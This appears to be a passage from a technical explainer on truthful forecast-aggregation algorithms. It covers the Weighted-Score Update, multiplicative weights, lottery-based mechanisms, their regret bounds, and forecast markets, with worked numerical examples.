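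Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, treat the weights as stakes in the weighted-score mechanism and reinvest the rewards. Their Weighted-Score Update changes model i's weight wᵢ to

wᵢ[1 + η(sᵢ − s̄)],

where s̄ is the weighted average score and η is the fraction of its weight that each model puts at risk, at most one half. A model that staked everything could lose nearly all its weight on one bad forecast and then take a long time to recover. Here the exact zero sum is useful even though no money changes hands, because it keeps the weights summing to 1. The limit on losses keeps them from becoming negative.

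The better-known multiplicative-weights algorithm multiplies each weight by 1 − η(1 − sᵢ), then divides all the weights by their total. This is the parimutuel-score scheme again, because each model's share is proportional to its stake times a score. The total depends on the outcome, so this algorithm isn't truthful either. Suppose ten models have equal weights, nine report 0%, and the tenth believes 50%. If the event happens, the nine lose much of their weight, so each extra point of score raises the tenth model's share by more than it would if the event didn't happen. With η = 0.5 and the Brier score, the tenth model maximizes its expected share by reporting about 62%.

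Bayesian model averaging multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then divides by the total. That is how the organizer divided the central-bank pot, except that the stakes can now differ. It also follows from the weighted-score formula if the score is the probability given to the actual outcome, and the organizer divides each reward by the pooled forecast's probability for that outcome. The new weight is then

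wᵢ + wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)/f̄ = wᵢfᵢ/f̄,

where fᵢ is model i's probability for what happened and f̄ is the pool's. Luo and colleagues prove an equivalence of this kind for models that report honestly. They have to assume honesty because this score is not proper.

The table applies the three rules to the models that forecast 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The initial weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and η is 0.5 in the first two rows.

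| Rule | New weights if the event happens | New weights if it does not | Is honesty best for the next weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-Score Update | 0.541, 0.244, 0.214 | 0.441, 0.269, 0.289 | Yes |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.546, 0.244, 0.210 | 0.426, 0.274, 0.299 | No |
| Bayesian averaging | 0.667, 0.208, 0.125 | 0.250, 0.313, 0.438 | Only if the rivals report the same belief |

The first two rules give similar weights, so the organizer gives up little by choosing the truthful one.

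There are also few other truthful rules to choose from. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, consider rules that calculate the next weights from the current weights, the reports and the outcome. They point out that every truthful rule of this kind is a zero-sum wagering mechanism in which no model can lose more than its stake.

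### How well the weighted group forecasts

Computer scientists judge such algorithms by their regret, which is the organizer's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Loss here is one minus the score. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

Freeman and colleagues prove that the Weighted-Score Update's regret is at most 2√(T ln K) for K models and T rounds. Let Lₜ be the best model's loss in round t minus the weighted average loss. The best model starts with a weight of 1/K, which the update multiplies by 1 − ηLₜ in each round. Since no weight can exceed 1,

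(1/K) · Π(1 − ηLₜ) ≤ 1.

Taking logarithms and using ln(1 − z) ≥ −z − z², which holds for z up to one half, gives

−Σ Lₜ ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT.

The left side is the regret, and setting η = √(ln K/T) gives the bound. For ten models and 10,000 questions, the regret is at most 303 points, or 0.03 per question. Because honest reporting is optimal for models that maximize their expected next weight, the bound also applies to the best model's beliefs, which the organizer never sees.

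For losses in general, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order, even with honest models. For the Brier score, the Hedge algorithm can do better by combining forecasts, but it is not truthful. Its regret grows with ln K and not with T. Freeman and colleagues compared the algorithms on two seasons of public forecasts of American football games. The Weighted-Score Update did about as well as multiplicative weights, and both did worse than Hedge. All the algorithms received the same recorded forecasts, so the comparison doesn't measure what an organizer might lose when forecasters misreport.

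The organizer may also want to choose a team of models each round. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) shows that treating every possible team as a single expert keeps the update truthful. There are 15,504 ways to choose five models from 20, but the regret bound depends on the logarithm of that number. If the team's loss also lies between 0 and 1, the bound is only about 1.8 times as large as for choosing one model. Keeping track of a weight for every team is the greater difficulty.

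### Honesty over many rounds

The Weighted-Score Update makes honesty optimal for a model that cares only about its next weight. A model that cares about later weights can gain by misreporting. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, two models start with equal weights. The first believes 70% in round 1 and 60% in round 2, while its rival reports 40% and then 0%. If η is above about 0.15, reporting 69.9% in round 1 gives the first model a higher expected weight after round 2 than reporting 70% does. (The paper puts this threshold at about 0.07, which seems to be a slip in the arithmetic.)

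With two models, the first model's weight w changes by ηw(1 − w) times the difference in scores. The factor w(1 − w) is largest when the weights are equal, so the model's expected gain in round 2 is largest if its weight is still close to one half. The model can therefore raise its expected final weight by reporting slightly closer to its rival in round 1, which makes its weight vary less. In this example, with η = 0.5, the model's best first report is about 69.4%, which raises its expected final weight by only about 0.000004. Freeman and colleagues left open whether the gain can be much larger in other cases.

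An organizer can remove the incentive to misreport by holding a separate lottery for each event. ELF does this to award a single prize, and Freeman and colleagues adapted it to repeated forecasts. Before each new round, their version runs a lottery for every past event and follows the model with the most wins. They proved that honesty is optimal for models that care about any future round, but could not prove that the regret per round shrinks to zero.

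Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, proved both properties for a modified version. For each past event, the organizer picks one model at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the model's loss on that event. The organizer then follows the model with the fewest points. All the lotteries are rerun before every round, so no model can adapt its report to earlier draws.

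The regret bound grows in proportion to √(TK) log T. Only one model's loss counts in each lottery, so the bound grows with √K, while the Weighted-Score Update's grows with √(ln K). For 100 models, these factors are 10 and 2.1. As with ELF, honesty also requires that the models regard the events as independent.

Regret can be lower if the models only have to be approximately honest. Frongillo and colleagues show that Follow the Regularized Leader, the family of algorithms they also use to award prizes, has regret proportional to √T over T rounds, measured against the models' true beliefs. This holds whichever future rounds the models are optimizing for, again assuming that they avoid inferior reports.

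### When the organizer consults one model at a time

Running every model on every question can take a lot of compute. If the organizer consults only one model per round, the organizer doesn't learn how the others would have done. The usual correction divides the consulted model's loss by its chance of being consulted, so that each model's estimated loss is right on average. But a model with a 1% chance can then have an estimated loss of 100, which would make some weights negative.

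Freeman and colleagues prevent this by occasionally choosing a model uniformly at random, regardless of the models' reports. Under their algorithm, WSU-UX, a model still maximizes its expected next weight by reporting truthfully. For K models and T questions, the algorithm's regret is at most 2(4T)^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). With ten models and 10,000 questions, this bound is about 0.67 per question, too high to be a useful guarantee. On the football data, WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3, a standard algorithm that is not truthful.

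Mortazavi and colleagues showed that for any choice of WSU-UX's parameters, there are sequences of losses on which its regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), so a better proof could not lower its regret bound below that rate. A month later, Zimmert and Marinov (2024) showed in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* that a small change to the algorithm, subtracting a correction from each loss, reduces the regret to the order of √(KT ln K). They also gave a more elaborate algorithm that reaches √(KT), the best possible rate even with honest models. Both algorithms stay truthful because each model's next weight changes linearly with its loss. Truthfulness therefore doesn't slow learning in this setting, at least for models that look only one round ahead.

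| Algorithm | Models consulted per round | Honesty is optimal for | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-Score Update | All | The next weight | √(T ln K) |
| Penalty-point lottery | All | Any future round | √(TK) log T |
| WSU-UX | One | The next weight | T^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3) |
| WSU-UX with corrected losses | One | The next weight | √(KT ln K) |
| Penalty-point lottery with random exploration | One | Any future round | T^(2/3)K^(1/3) log T |

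Komiyama and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no exactly truthful algorithm can do much better than theirs when the models' objectives include every future round.

### Paying for a better pooled forecast

Zero-sum rewards redistribute weight or money among the models, but the group as a whole earns no more for a better pooled forecast, because the rewards always add up to zero. For the total to rise when the forecast improves, someone outside the group has to supply the extra reward.

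In *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, a client pays for improvements to its forecast. The client might be a wind-power producer that needs to predict its output before bidding in an electricity market. It submits its own forecast and the rate it will pay for each unit of improvement in the score. The sellers submit forecasts and stakes, and the market operator combines their forecasts using the stakes as weights.

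Suppose the client forecasts 50% and offers $1,000 per unit of improvement in the Brier score, and the three models from the worked example are the sellers. Their stake-weighted average is 60%. If the event happens, the pool scores 0.84 and the client scores 0.75, so the client owes $90. If it does not happen, the pool scores 0.64, which is below the client's 0.75, so the client owes nothing. The sellers also compete for one another's stakes under the weighted-score formula, and this competition needs no outside money.

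Outside money doesn't solve the problem of honesty, because the market divides the client's payment in proportion to stake times score. Paying each model instead for its own contribution, measured by how much the pool's score falls when the organizer leaves that model out, gives the model a reason to correct for its rivals' reports rather than report its own belief. Suppose a model has a quarter of the weight and believes 70%, while its rivals' average is 50%. An honest report brings the pool to 55% and has an expected reward of 0.0175. A report of 100% brings the pool to 62.5%, closer to what the model believes, and nearly doubles the expected reward to 0.034.

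The client could instead reward each model for the amount by which its score beats the client's. Honesty would then be optimal, but two models with the same information would both receive the full reward, even if the second added nothing to the pool.

A developer training its own models can create the extra reward for free, so the choice depends on which forecasts it will use. If it needs only the pooled forecast, it can reward every model with the pool's score and let them learn to offset one another's errors. If it will also use the models separately, it should score each one on its own forecast, because a model trained to correct a group may be badly calibrated on its own.
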